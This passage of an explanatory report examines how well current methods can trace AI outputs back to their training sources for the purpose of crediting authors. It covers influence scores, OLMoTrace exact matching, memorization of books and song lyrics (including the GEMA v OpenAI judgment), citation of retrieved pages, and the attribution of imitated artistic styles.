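change in the output's value = −(sum of mᵢ over the items in G)

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Ilyas and Engstrom showed that these sums match the effects of actual removal almost perfectly. This is the strongest result for any method here, and it shows that accurate tracing is possible in principle. But the experiments were small, and the backward pass for each output takes about as much computation as training the model. The prediction is also still a sum, so it would miss the joint effect of Ana's and Ben's foxes. Random tests would seldom reveal this error, because removing one percent of the data removes both drawings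 only about once in 10,000 attempts.

Other methods that follow the training run are less accurate, even when they have the right seed and the right order. Deng and colleagues left an item out of a single training step, kept everything else the same, and compared the real effect with the estimate. With their correction for the AdamW optimizer, the rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.84 for GPT-2. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.28 with large training steps to 0.67 with small ones. Without the correction, it never exceeded 0.33 on the Llama model. The accuracy of a company's scores would therefore depend partly on settings it chose for other reasons, such as finishing the training quickly.

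### What researchers have tested on larger models

Researchers have calculated influence scores for models close to commercial size, but have mostly checked the scores in weaker ways. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and did not check their scores against retraining. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that TrackStar found fewer of the passages stating a fact than BM25 did. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which EK-FAC placed documents supporting a fact in its top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

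The experiments that removed text and retrained used much smaller models or a short final stage of training. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest collection had 5.6 billion tokens, while developers of commercial models train on trillions. None of these studies removed an author's works from the main training data of a model with billions of parameters and retrained it. The outputs were also short. Yu and colleagues traced single-token answers and say that longer outputs may behave differently, while a dispute over credit is more likely to concern a page of prose.

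Computing time is part of the reason. Yu and colleagues' EK-FAC scores took about 39 hours to calculate on one graphics processor for 5,000 documents and 200 questions, including the separate score for each token, while BM25 took six seconds. EK-FAC would need close to a year for a million documents at the same rate, though a company could use many processors, store compressed gradients or examine only a shortlist.

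A company could test its own system for much less. Before the main training run, it could add invented facts to the data, some in one document and some in hundreds, along with decoys. After training, it could measure how many of the right documents its scores found. This would need no retraining, and an outside auditor could choose the facts. But the test would measure only whether the scores find the documents that state a fact. To learn whether those documents caused an output, the company would have to train again without some of them, which it could afford for a short final stage of training but probably not for the whole model.

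## Tracing outputs that repeat or retrieve a source

When a model repeats a page of a novel word for word, a company can find the page with an ordinary search of the training data, without influence scores. When a chatbot fetches a web page before answering, the company can record which page it fetched. These outputs are the easiest to credit, although a company can still name the wrong person.

### Searching the training data for exact matches

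The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo answer that also appear word for word in that data. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

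The search is fast because Ai2 sorts the data in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text in order of the words that follow it, like a dictionary. Suppose an answer contains "the fox held a lantern", and the nearest entries in the index begin "the fox held a grudge" and "the fox held a letter". The answer's phrase falls between these two entries, so its longest match must be with one of them. A single lookup therefore shows that the training data contains "the fox held a" but not the whole phrase. The program repeats this lookup starting at each word of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match cannot continue past the end of a sentence.

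Most matches are uninteresting, since any long text contains phrases like "at the end of the". The tool therefore multiplies the frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 matches for a 458-token answer. Four words that each make up 2 percent of the training text have a product of about one in six million. Two names that each make up 0.001 percent have a product of one in ten billion, so the tool would keep the names and might drop the longer phrase.

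For each remaining match, the tool retrieves up to ten documents, choosing ten at random if there are more. It ranks them with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query, and highlights the matches in the answer, using brighter colors for matches with more relevant documents. A human expert rated the documents' relevance in 98 conversations with an earlier version. The top-ranked document averaged 1.9 out of 3 and the top five averaged 1.4, so even the top-ranked document was often only loosely related to the answer.

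This search requires the full training data. Any developer could run it on its own collection, but for most commercial models, a law would have to make the company do the search or give an auditor access to the data.

### What a match leaves open

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the process as "enabling identification and attribution of memorised content". Its example is an answer about the singer Celine Dion, with matches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many biographies could contain those words, and a model that had learned the facts might write the same words without having memorized any biography.

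Even when the model did learn a phrase from its training data, the search may find the wrong copy. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. The line is well known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction may have had little influence on the output. Similarly, if 500 websites have reposted a poem and only one names the poet, a random sample of ten copies would include that one 2 percent of the time. The company would have to trace the poem back to its first publication, which requires knowledge of the poem's history rather than of the model.

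Small changes in wording also make the search less reliable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match in two, and the shorter pieces appear in many programs. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

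A model can also write a lot of text that doesn't match its training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to check an OLMo model's moral reasoning for matches and found little overlap in any language tested. Of the words that did match, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent were in its decisions.

### How much of a book a model memorizes

A long match with distinctive text is much stronger evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models with public weights. For passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent probability would get all 50 right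 only about once in 200 attempts.

The table shows how much of two books each model can reproduce in this way. The training data of all three models included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright suit against Meta, which makes the Llama models.

| Model | Book | Share reproduced with at least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
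|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

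Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages the team sampled from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A particular author therefore can't learn much from an average or from a result for another model. The 200 books also aren't a fair sample of Books3, because the team deliberately picked half of them, including famous titles and books by the plaintiffs.

Cooper and colleagues also checked whether a model could score highly on a book by chance. They tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. So when a model readily produces 50 distinctive tokens of a book, it almost certainly learned them from some copy of that text.

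A model that reproduces a passage from a book may have learned it from another source. Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A company that searched only a library of books might credit Coates with Obama's words.

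Figures for commercial products are harder to interpret. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but a product may block text that its model could produce. Memorized text may also never come up in use. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recovered some passages that would be unlikely to appear in 100,000 ordinary attempts. A duty to credit outputs would not apply to such passages until a user received one.

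In ordinary use, AI outputs often share short strings with existing text but rarely long ones. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) gave several models everyday writing tasks and compared the results with text on the internet. The rate of word-for-word reproduction ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini to over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus, and was similar in real conversations. Few answers contained very long copied strings or consisted mostly of copied text. These models are now old, and some of the overlap may be stock phrases that nobody would expect to see credited, but the results suggest that exact matching could settle only a small share of disputes over credit.

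### Memorized lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, a German collecting society for music, had brought against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot short, plain questions about the songs with web search turned off, and it had answered with recognizable versions of the lyrics.

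OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. To prove it, the company gave the chatbot a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the contrast between this riddle and GEMA's plain questions supported GEMA. It compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and ruled out a chance match because the texts were too long and complex. It also rejected the idea that the chatbot had created the same words independently.

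So the court established, without using influence scores, that the lyrics had affected the outputs. This was reasonable, since the parties agreed on the training data and the matches were long. The court also did not need to determine which website's copy of a song the model had learned from, because every copy contained the same lyricist's words. Even when redundant copies make it hard to identify the source document, the author can still be identifiable.

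The court held that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though nobody could point to a separate file inside it. It compared this to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a song despite storing it in altered form. The outputs also infringed, even when they mixed real lyrics with invented ones. In the answer about "36 Grad", a correct 25-word refrain came before a made-up verse, and for "Männer" four correct lines totaling 15 words were enough. The court held OpenAI responsible, not the users. It also rejected the exception for quotations, because a model cannot pursue the purpose that quotation requires, such as discussing the work.

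In a separate claim, GEMA tried to stop the chatbot from crediting altered lyrics to the lyricists, but the court dismissed it. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the chatbot had named the bands that perform the songs, not the people who wrote the words, so the lyricists had no false credit to complain about. For the other songs, GEMA relied on the general right of personality, which in German law can protect people against having someone else's work attributed to them. The court held that the altered lyrics were still adaptations of the lyricists' own texts. It added that the credits affected only the lyricists' professional lives, and not seriously enough to justify an order.

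GEMA's alternative argument relied on section 13 of the German Copyright Act, which lets authors decide whether a work carries their name. The court held that this argument did not apply because it had already prohibited the outputs altogether. It explained that an order barring only the use of an author's name matters when the author wants to allow an altered version or has to accept it, for example because they have licensed it. The court also did not decide whether the altered lyrics were distortions that violated the right of integrity.

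The dismissal therefore does not establish that a company may put authors' names on garbled versions of their work. A duty to credit authors would apply mainly to outputs that a company may lawfully publish, and the court thought a separate claim about the name could matter for those outputs. Lyricists might then want credit for an accurate refrain but not for the invented verse after it. The company could state in a notice that the output contains lines from a named song and that other lines are not by the song's author.

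The judgment has been appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Its header gives no decision date for the appeal, and the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the appeal as pending. In July 2026, the lower court took the same view of memorization in a case about the music generator Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

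American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of what it memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to get out of the model, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. Whether the law treats the model as a copy matters less for a duty to credit outputs, since an output can repeat a work either way.

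### Citing documents fetched for an answer

In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article for Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan argue that giving credit has become much easier now that many chatbots fetch documents before answering. They believe AI systems can name their sources, "not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving". They discuss credit as a practice, not as a legal duty.

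They describe two designs. Anthropic's Claude divides the documents it retrieves into numbered chunks and cites the numbers, which the software turns into links. An optional feature copies the supporting passage from the source, so the quotation is exact. Models from Pleias, a developer of small open models, write the answer and the supporting quotation together. This allows more flexible quotations but cannot fully guarantee that they match the source.

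Neither design ensures that the claim came from the cited page. Hardinges and Bejan say systems can attach claims to sources "where those claims can be corroborated". A model may have learned a fact in training and then cited a fetched page that confirms it. Readers can still use that page to check the fact, but the credit may go to an author whose page had no effect on the answer.

When a model retrieves a page, a company can test the page's influence with little computation and no retraining. It removes the page from the input, runs the model again with the same random choices, and sees whether the answer changes. If two news sites carry the same agency report, removing one may change nothing because the other is still there, as with Ana's and Ben's foxes, so the company should also remove both together. Even that may make no difference if the model learned the fact in training.

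Systems also leave out credits. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 percent of responses from leading search-enabled models named no source. That figure does not measure how often the citations in the other responses were wrong. Suppose an answer makes eight claims that need a source and cites pages for five of them, but only four of those pages support the claim. Its citations are 80 percent precise, and half its claims are correctly cited. The study's figure would still count this answer as a success because it named at least one source. A legal duty would need measurements of both precision and the share of claims correctly cited, and somebody would have to check the cited pages to produce them.

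Even a correct link may not name an author. Creative Commons recommends giving a work's title, author, source and license, and Hardinges and Bejan note that AI citations often fall short of this. If a link is labeled only with a newspaper's name, readers have to click it to see which journalist wrote the article.

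## Tracing an imitated style to an artist

When a picture imitates an artist's style but copies none of her drawings, the training data contains no matching image to look up. How hard it is to trace the style depends largely on what people already know about the model and the prompt.

### From a known source to an unnamed blend

The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, and within days a developer trained an image model on his drawings and released it. That model's style can be traced to Kim without an influence score. The developer probably started from an existing model, though, because one artist's drawings are too few to teach a model what everything looks like. When the model draws a crowded street in Kim's style, it may use linework learned from Kim and buses learned from the work of thousands of photographers. A notice saying that the model learned from Kim would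 be accurate about the style but would omit the sources of the rest of the picture.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action filed in California in 2023, Sarah Andersen and other artists complain that people can type an artist's name and get new pictures in that artist's style. A name in the prompt is better evidence of what the user wanted than of what the model drew on. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts that each named two artists from a set of five. In most cases one style dominated, and it belonged to the artist the model imitated better. The researchers suspect that this artist's style was more common in the training data. A company that credited everyone named in a prompt would sometimes credit an artist whose style is hardly visible in the picture.

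In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users turned their own photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Geddes concedes that credit would not have helped, because viewers already knew whose style it was. But outsiders could not tell whether the model had learned the style from film stills, posters or fan drawings, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Many animators and background painters helped create the style, so it is unclear whether a credit should name the studio, its best-known director or those artists.

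The hardest case is a picture whose prompt names no artist. Suppose a user asks for a fox with a lantern in soft colors and thick brushstrokes, and the result looks a little like the work of six illustrators. Viewers may disagree about whom the picture resembles, so any credit would have to rest on measurement.

### What a style score measures

Researchers usually measure similarity in style with the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli and colleagues trained on about half a million pictures tagged by artist, medium and movement. CSD turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers. The score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare a generated picture with an artist's style, researchers usually average its scores against several of that artist's works.

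Somepalli and colleagues supposed that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, points out that they did not test this reading, and checks something it depends on. If a high score is to identify an artist, that artist's works must resemble one another more than they resemble anybody else's. For each of 89 artists, Frochte calculated

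gap = median score between the artist's own works − highest median score with the works of any other artist

The gap was negative for 20 of them. The table gives four examples.

| Artist | Median score among the artist's own works | Closest other artist | Median score with that artist's works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Levitan | 0.289 | Ivan Shishkin | 0.319 |
| Gustave Doré | 0.263 | Francisco Goya | 0.330 |
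| Kawanabe Kyōsai | 0.449 | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0.534 |
| John Singer Sargent | 0.270 | Edward Hopper | 0.284 |

Levitan and Shishkin both painted Russian forests in the nineteenth century. Levitan used softer colors and looser brushwork, while Shishkin painted trees with a botanist's precision, but the median scores do not reflect this difference. Results for individual artists are uncertain because the collection has only 10 to 27 works by each, and the gap was clearly below zero for just three of the twenty artists. The overall rate is more reliable. With ten works per artist, it was between 19 and 28 percent in this collection and two larger ones.

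Some of the confusion between artists can be corrected. Two works by the same artist scored 0.496 on average if they used the same technique and 0.366 if they didn't, so a painter who also made prints looks less consistent than she is. When Frochte compared only paintings, the number of artists with a negative gap fell from 15 to 9 out of 67. Goya's works are so alike that they lie close to many artists with more varied output, and he was the closest rival of seven artists. With scores against an artist's whole set of works, a correction that lowers the score of pictures with many near neighbors reduced the failures from 12 to 4. Matching the subject as well as the technique made the results worse, because painters differ partly in what they choose to paint.

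With either repair, some artists who share a tradition, such as Zurbarán and Velázquez, are still mistaken for each other. Frochte tried three other image networks, and some artists were still confused with one another on every one. The problem also grows with the number of artists, since each new artist is another possible wrong match. In a collection of 1,639 artists, 39 percent had a negative gap, and 18 percent still failed with both the correction and scoring against whole sets of works. A commercial image model may have been trained on works by far more artists.

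Frochte then scored pictures from four image generators. The intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 pictures imitating four artists with a positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 imitating four artists with a negative gap. To check whether the generators had failed to learn the latter four styles, Frochte also trained a generator further on the works of artists in three look-alike pairs. At least 85 percent of the pictures made for the artist with the negative gap still scored closer to the other artist in the pair. A company that relied on the raw score would usually have credited the wrong painter for these pictures, even though it knew whose works it had trained on.

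Like other measures of resemblance, CSD also doesn't account for the generator's training data, so a model trained on all of Shishkin's paintings and none of Levitan's could produce landscapes that score well for Levitan. The scores are still useful for shortlisting artists, especially those whose work is distinctive enough to pass Frochte's test.

### How many pictures a model needs

An artist's claim is more plausible if the model was trained on enough of her work to learn her style. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much is enough. Ideally, they would have trained many models on different numbers of pictures by the same artist, but that costs too much, so they compared different artists within one model.

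They took 400 classical and 400 modern artists and estimated how many of each artist's pictures were in the training data. They prompted the model with each artist's name to make 1,000 pictures, and used CSD to score how closely these matched the most similar training pictures by that artist. Finally, they sorted the artists by number of training pictures and used a statistical test to find the first point where the scores jumped.

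| Model | Pictures in the training collection | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 330 | 292 |

The preprint, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), gave lower thresholds for the three Stable Diffusion models, from 112 to 241. The final version compares generated pictures with only the ten most similar training pictures, which may explain part of the change. Verma and colleagues also trained models on new concepts in varying amounts, and the resulting thresholds were within 10 percent of their estimates. The estimates are therefore probably the right order of magnitude for these models, but a court should not treat 208 or 416 as an exact boundary.

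Three hundred pictures out of 2.3 billion is about one in 7.7 million. A model can imitate an artist's style on request even when that artist's work is a tiny share of its training data.

The threshold is less helpful for deciding an individual claim. Verma and colleagues say that their method can estimate it for artists in general but not for Van Gogh in particular. The threshold also concerns prompts that name the artist. An illustrator with 50 pictures in the training data may fall below it and still have influenced outputs whose prompts never mentioned her, especially if many others draw in a similar style.

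Even counting an artist's pictures is difficult. When a caption mentioned a person or an artist, the image showed that person or that artist's work only about 60 percent of the time. Other captions use a different version of the name. The preprint's first count found 19 pictures for the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, yet the model imitated him well. A search for "Mossa" alone found 15,850. A company that searched only for full names could wrongly tell an artist that its model was trained on very little of her work.

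Frochte's results also raise doubt about Verma and colleagues' assumptions that CSD can tell artists apart and that one artist's score does not depend on which others are in the data. Both assumptions could fail for an obscure painter who resembles a famous one, because the model may have learned the shared style from the famous painter's works. Her high score would then wrongly suggest that the model had learned to imitate her from a few of her own pictures.

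### Learning a style from a handful of paintings

A model can learn a style from far fewer pictures if someone trains it further on those pictures alone. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested whether this works even when the original model was trained on almost no art. They trained an image model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar pictures. In a check of 10,000 images, about 0.7 percent still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 3.2 percent before filtering. The part of the model that processes prompts was trained only on text, which might have included the fact that Monet was a painter but could not have included his paintings.

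The team then picked 17 artists and trained a small set of extra parameters on 9 to 50 paintings by each. One part of the training taught the model to reproduce the paintings when the prompt contained a made-up code word for the style. The other part penalized any change in its response to the same prompt without the code word, which discouraged the model from applying the artist's style to every picture.

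Forty-two people gave 2,242 answers about which of two pictures better matched an artist's style. They preferred the new model's picture to one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, in 76 percent of comparisons. They preferred it in only 31.5 percent of comparisons with a technique that uses Stable Diffusion to copy the style of a reference picture. Earlier exposure to art therefore seems to help, but a model can imitate a style without it.

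This is unusually clear evidence of influence. The model had seen almost no paintings, and after somebody showed it about twenty by one artist, it began to produce pictures in that artist's manner. The style could not have come from another painter. Evidence of this kind would suit Kim's case, where the developer's own records identify the drawings. But an artist who keeps her work out of a company's main training data can still be imitated, since any user with a dozen scans can add her style later. The user would then have the records, and a duty that applied only to large AI companies would not cover the person who knew the source.

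Ren and colleagues also ran an attribution method on some of the pictures. For one in Picasso's style, the five highest-ranked training images all came from the art examples. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the highest-ranked images were photographs. Those rankings may be fair for each picture as a whole, since the model had learned from the photographs what people and places look like. But a company that credited only the top names would credit photographers for a picture clearly in Matisse's style.

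Crediting an artist for style requires a score that measures style separately from everything else in the picture. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a watercolor dog, where the dog may come from one training picture and the watercolor style from another. Their method runs the same noisy picture through the model with two captions that differ in one respect, such as style. It records how the model's internal activity differs between the two, repeats this at several stages of noise removal, and looks for training pictures that produce a similar pattern.

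In one test, researchers trained a model on pictures of blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for red triangles. Of the ten highest-ranked training pictures, 92 percent had the right shape when the method searched by shape, and 94 percent had the right color when it searched by color. With TRAK, 34 percent had the right shape, about what random selection would give if the three kinds of picture were equally common.

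This test counted a training picture as correct if it had the right shape or color. That is reasonable when the data contain only one kind of triangle, because nothing else could have taught the model about triangles. But with thousands of watercolorists in the data, any watercolor would count as correct, whether or not it had affected the picture of the dog. The method may separate style from subject well, but this test cannot show that it finds the right watercolorist.

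### Removing a style and measuring the difference

Group removal directly tests whether a group of training works influenced a picture. Murata and colleagues, at Sony AI and Stanford, approximate it with GUDA, which scores a style by how much better the full model fits the picture than a model without that style. GUDA measures fit with a lower bound on the logarithm of the picture's probability, because the exact value is slow to calculate. To estimate this bound, it adds noise to the picture at 100 strengths and measures how well each model removes it. It uses the same noise for every model so that chance differences largely cancel.

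GUDA uses unlearning to get the model without the style. It takes a training picture in that style and replaces the style words in its description, for example changing "energetic" and "dynamic forms" to "grayscale" and "soft shading". It then trains a copy of the model to respond to the old description as the original model responds to the new one. A second term in the training objective keeps the copy's behavior on all other styles close to the original's. The company only has to make one copy per style and can reuse the copies for every new picture.

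The experiment described earlier, which scored 16 of 60 styles, used 400 pictures of the same 20 subjects for each style. The prompts described the styles without naming them, and some of the resulting pictures visibly mixed several styles, much like the unnamed blend. The table adds a third method, a second measure of agreement with retraining, and computing time to the earlier results.

| Method | Same top style as retraining | Average overlap of the top three styles | Hours for 320 pictures |
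|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 40.5% | 8.9 |
| Similarity, using a general image network | 33.8% | 29.1% | Under a minute in total |
| Unlearning the output, then adding up scores by style | 4.7% | 24.9% | 158.6 |
| Retraining without each style | – | – | 46.1 |

GUDA does only modestly better than similarity, given how much more computation it needs. The comparison also used CLIP, a general network that learned from pictures and their captions, and a style measure such as CSD might have done better. Unlearning the output did poorly, which suggests that a method designed to rank single pictures may not work for an artist's whole catalog.

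Some of GUDA's apparent errors may come from the standard it was compared with. On a simpler collection of small photographs in ten classes, Murata and colleagues measured the fit of the same retrained models with both the lower bound and a slower estimate of the probability itself. The two measures gave the same top class for only 68 percent of pictures. GUDA agreed with the lower bound on 73 percent and with the slower estimate on 65 percent. Two experts who both retrained the model but measured fit differently could therefore name different artists in court.

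The most serious limit for a duty to credit artists is that the experiment removed each style only from a final stage of training. Every model it compared began as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a huge collection of pictures. Ren and colleagues estimate that more than 191 million images, a third of a collection used to train its close relative, version 1.4, contain art. When Murata and colleagues took out "Cubism", they removed 400 pictures but left whatever the base model had learned from Picasso and Braque. The score measures only what those 400 pictures added. If the base model could already paint in a Cubist manner, the score might be close to zero even though Cubist painters had shaped the output.

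That limit would matter less for Kim, whose drawings the developer added on purpose, than for the artists in *Andersen*, whose complaint concerns the main training data. The 16 styles, such as "Crayon", "Cartoon" and "Byzantine", also do not belong to individual artists. Each style had the same number of pictures, and no picture appeared in more than one style. Real artists differ greatly in output, and a single picture may belong to a painter, her studio and a movement at once. Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups for future work.

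In a related experiment, Serrà and colleagues retrained image models from scratch without a random 40 percent of the data, and found that pictures generated from the same starting noise remained strikingly similar to the originals. Random removal leaves about 60 percent of every artist's work in place, so this does not show that removing all of an artist's work would have no effect. But it does make similarity between the original picture and the retrained model's version weak evidence about any particular source.

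### What would justify "influenced by this artist"

The easiest case is a model that someone trained further on one artist's work. The training record and a visible likeness between the output and that work should be enough for a credit, without an influence score.

If the prompt names the artist, the company should check that her works were in the data, including under other versions of her name. It can then remove her name from the prompt and run it again from the same starting noise. If the style stays the same, the name had little effect, and the prompt is a poor reason to credit her. If the style disappears, the model had learned to connect it with her name, though it may have done so partly from other people's pictures, such as fan drawings with her name in the caption. A credit would still be reasonable if most of the pictures it learned the connection from were her own.

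When nobody is named, the company needs evidence that separates the artist from her closest rivals. A style score can identify those rivals, provided that it passes Frochte's test for this artist and compares works in the same technique. The company would then have to estimate how the picture would change if the training data left out her works, each rival's works, or all of them together. If leaving out her works changes the picture and leaving out any one rival's does not, "influenced by this artist" is justified. Often, leaving out any one artist's works will probably change little and leaving out all of them will change a lot, as with Ana's and Ben's foxes. The evidence then supports crediting the group, but not her alone.

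No experiment on a model can show who developed a style first. If a teacher has thirty students who paint as she does, the model could learn her style from their works, and removing hers from the training data might have no effect. An art historian might still trace the model's picture to her. A duty based on counterfactual influence would credit the students, while one based on artistic descent would credit the teacher, even if the model was never trained on her paintings. Some works are also hard to attribute. About a tenth of those in Frochte's collection had a qualified attribution, such as to a master's workshop or a copyist, and the company would have to decide whether to remove them along with the master's own.

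Crediting a tradition would often be more accurate than crediting a person. When Frochte changed the image network, a painter's closest rival often changed too, but nearly always stayed within the same tradition. Monet's was Gustave Loiseau on one network and Alfred Sisley on another, so "Influenced by French Impressionism" would have been right both times. But a label that names only her tradition would not help a living illustrator who wants readers to find her work and perhaps commission some.

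## Whether large training sets leave any single source

The best evidence that an artist influenced a picture is that leaving her works out of the training data would change it. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that such changes shrink as an image model's training set grows, because each item matters less to an output. They call this attribution decay. MIT's announcement of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), suggests that for models trained on large datasets, the question of whose work went into a picture may often have no answer. If so, better influence scores would not help, because there would be no single source to identify.

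### Switching off the parts that saw a work

Testing each work's influence by removing it from the training data normally takes one training run per work. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a "diffusion ensemble", a set of image models each trained on a different part of the data. At every step of noise removal, each model predicts the noise, and the ensemble uses the average. To find out what the ensemble would have generated without a certain work, the researchers switch off every model trained on that work and generate the picture again from the same random noise.

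Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers distribute works among the components. Suppose six works are each assigned to a different pair of four components. Ana's drawing goes to components 1 and 2, and the others go to 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. Switching off 1 and 2 removes every trace of Ana's drawing, but the other five works were each used to train component 3, component 4, or both. With 22 components and each work in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations, so 22 training runs can replace several hundred thousand. All the works by one artist can share a combination, so the researchers can remove them together.

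The remaining components were never trained on the removed work, so the removal is exact. But the result differs a little from a model retrained on everything else. In the example, the work in components 3 and 4 now has twice its former weight.

### How the effect shrank

For each picture, Dai and Gifford calculated the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest distance between the picture and any version of it made with one source removed

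A large radius means that at least one source mattered, while a radius of zero means that removing any one source does not change the picture at all.

According to MIT, the researchers trained 24 ensembles on 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of images, so each doubling of the training set reduced it by the same proportion. If the power were one quarter, a value chosen only for illustration, 16 times as many images would halve the radius. Such a curve approaches zero but never reaches it. A picture caption in MIT's announcement, which says the output "won't change appreciably", is therefore more accurate than the statement elsewhere in the announcement that it "doesn't change" (Gordon, 2026).

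The preprint reports a radius of exactly zero for 14 of 3,731 pictures of handwritten digits. No pixel in those 14 changed in any of the removals, each of which took away about 316 of the nearly 60,000 training digits. But every pixel had to be black or white, which can hide small changes.

Dai and Gifford also found the decay when they trained 1,282 small models to test removal by actual retraining. It appeared too in models that respond to text prompts, and under measures that compare what pictures show instead of their pixels. In the 2024 version, two of the four measures of that kind had shown no statistically significant decline.

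The researchers also removed whole artists and whole people from the training data. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces a portrait from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, beside the portraits the model would have made without each artist in turn. The portraits look very much alike.

| Collection | Images | Sources removed in turn | Average images per source |
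|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces (faces from artworks) | 1,336 | 744 artists | 1.8 |
| Landscapes from ArtBench | 6,414 | 946 artists | 6.8 |
| ArtBench | 50,000 | 2,108 artists | 24 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 162,770 | 8,192 people | 20 |

Removing one of the 744 artists often meant removing a single image. Even in ArtBench, the average artist had far fewer than the 200 to 400 pictures that commercial-scale models seemed to need before they could imitate an artist by name, though those models also trained on far more pictures overall. The results are therefore weak evidence about an illustrator with thousands of drawings online.

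Outputs from the same collection also vary in how much they depend on one source. Kaptur, a trade site on visual technology, describes another picture from the model trained on 1,336 artworks. It most resembled a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed substantially when Dai and Gifford removed everything by Campin from the training set. For a picture from the model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing Thomas Jones's work changed almost nothing. So a particular picture may still have a main source even when the average radius is small.

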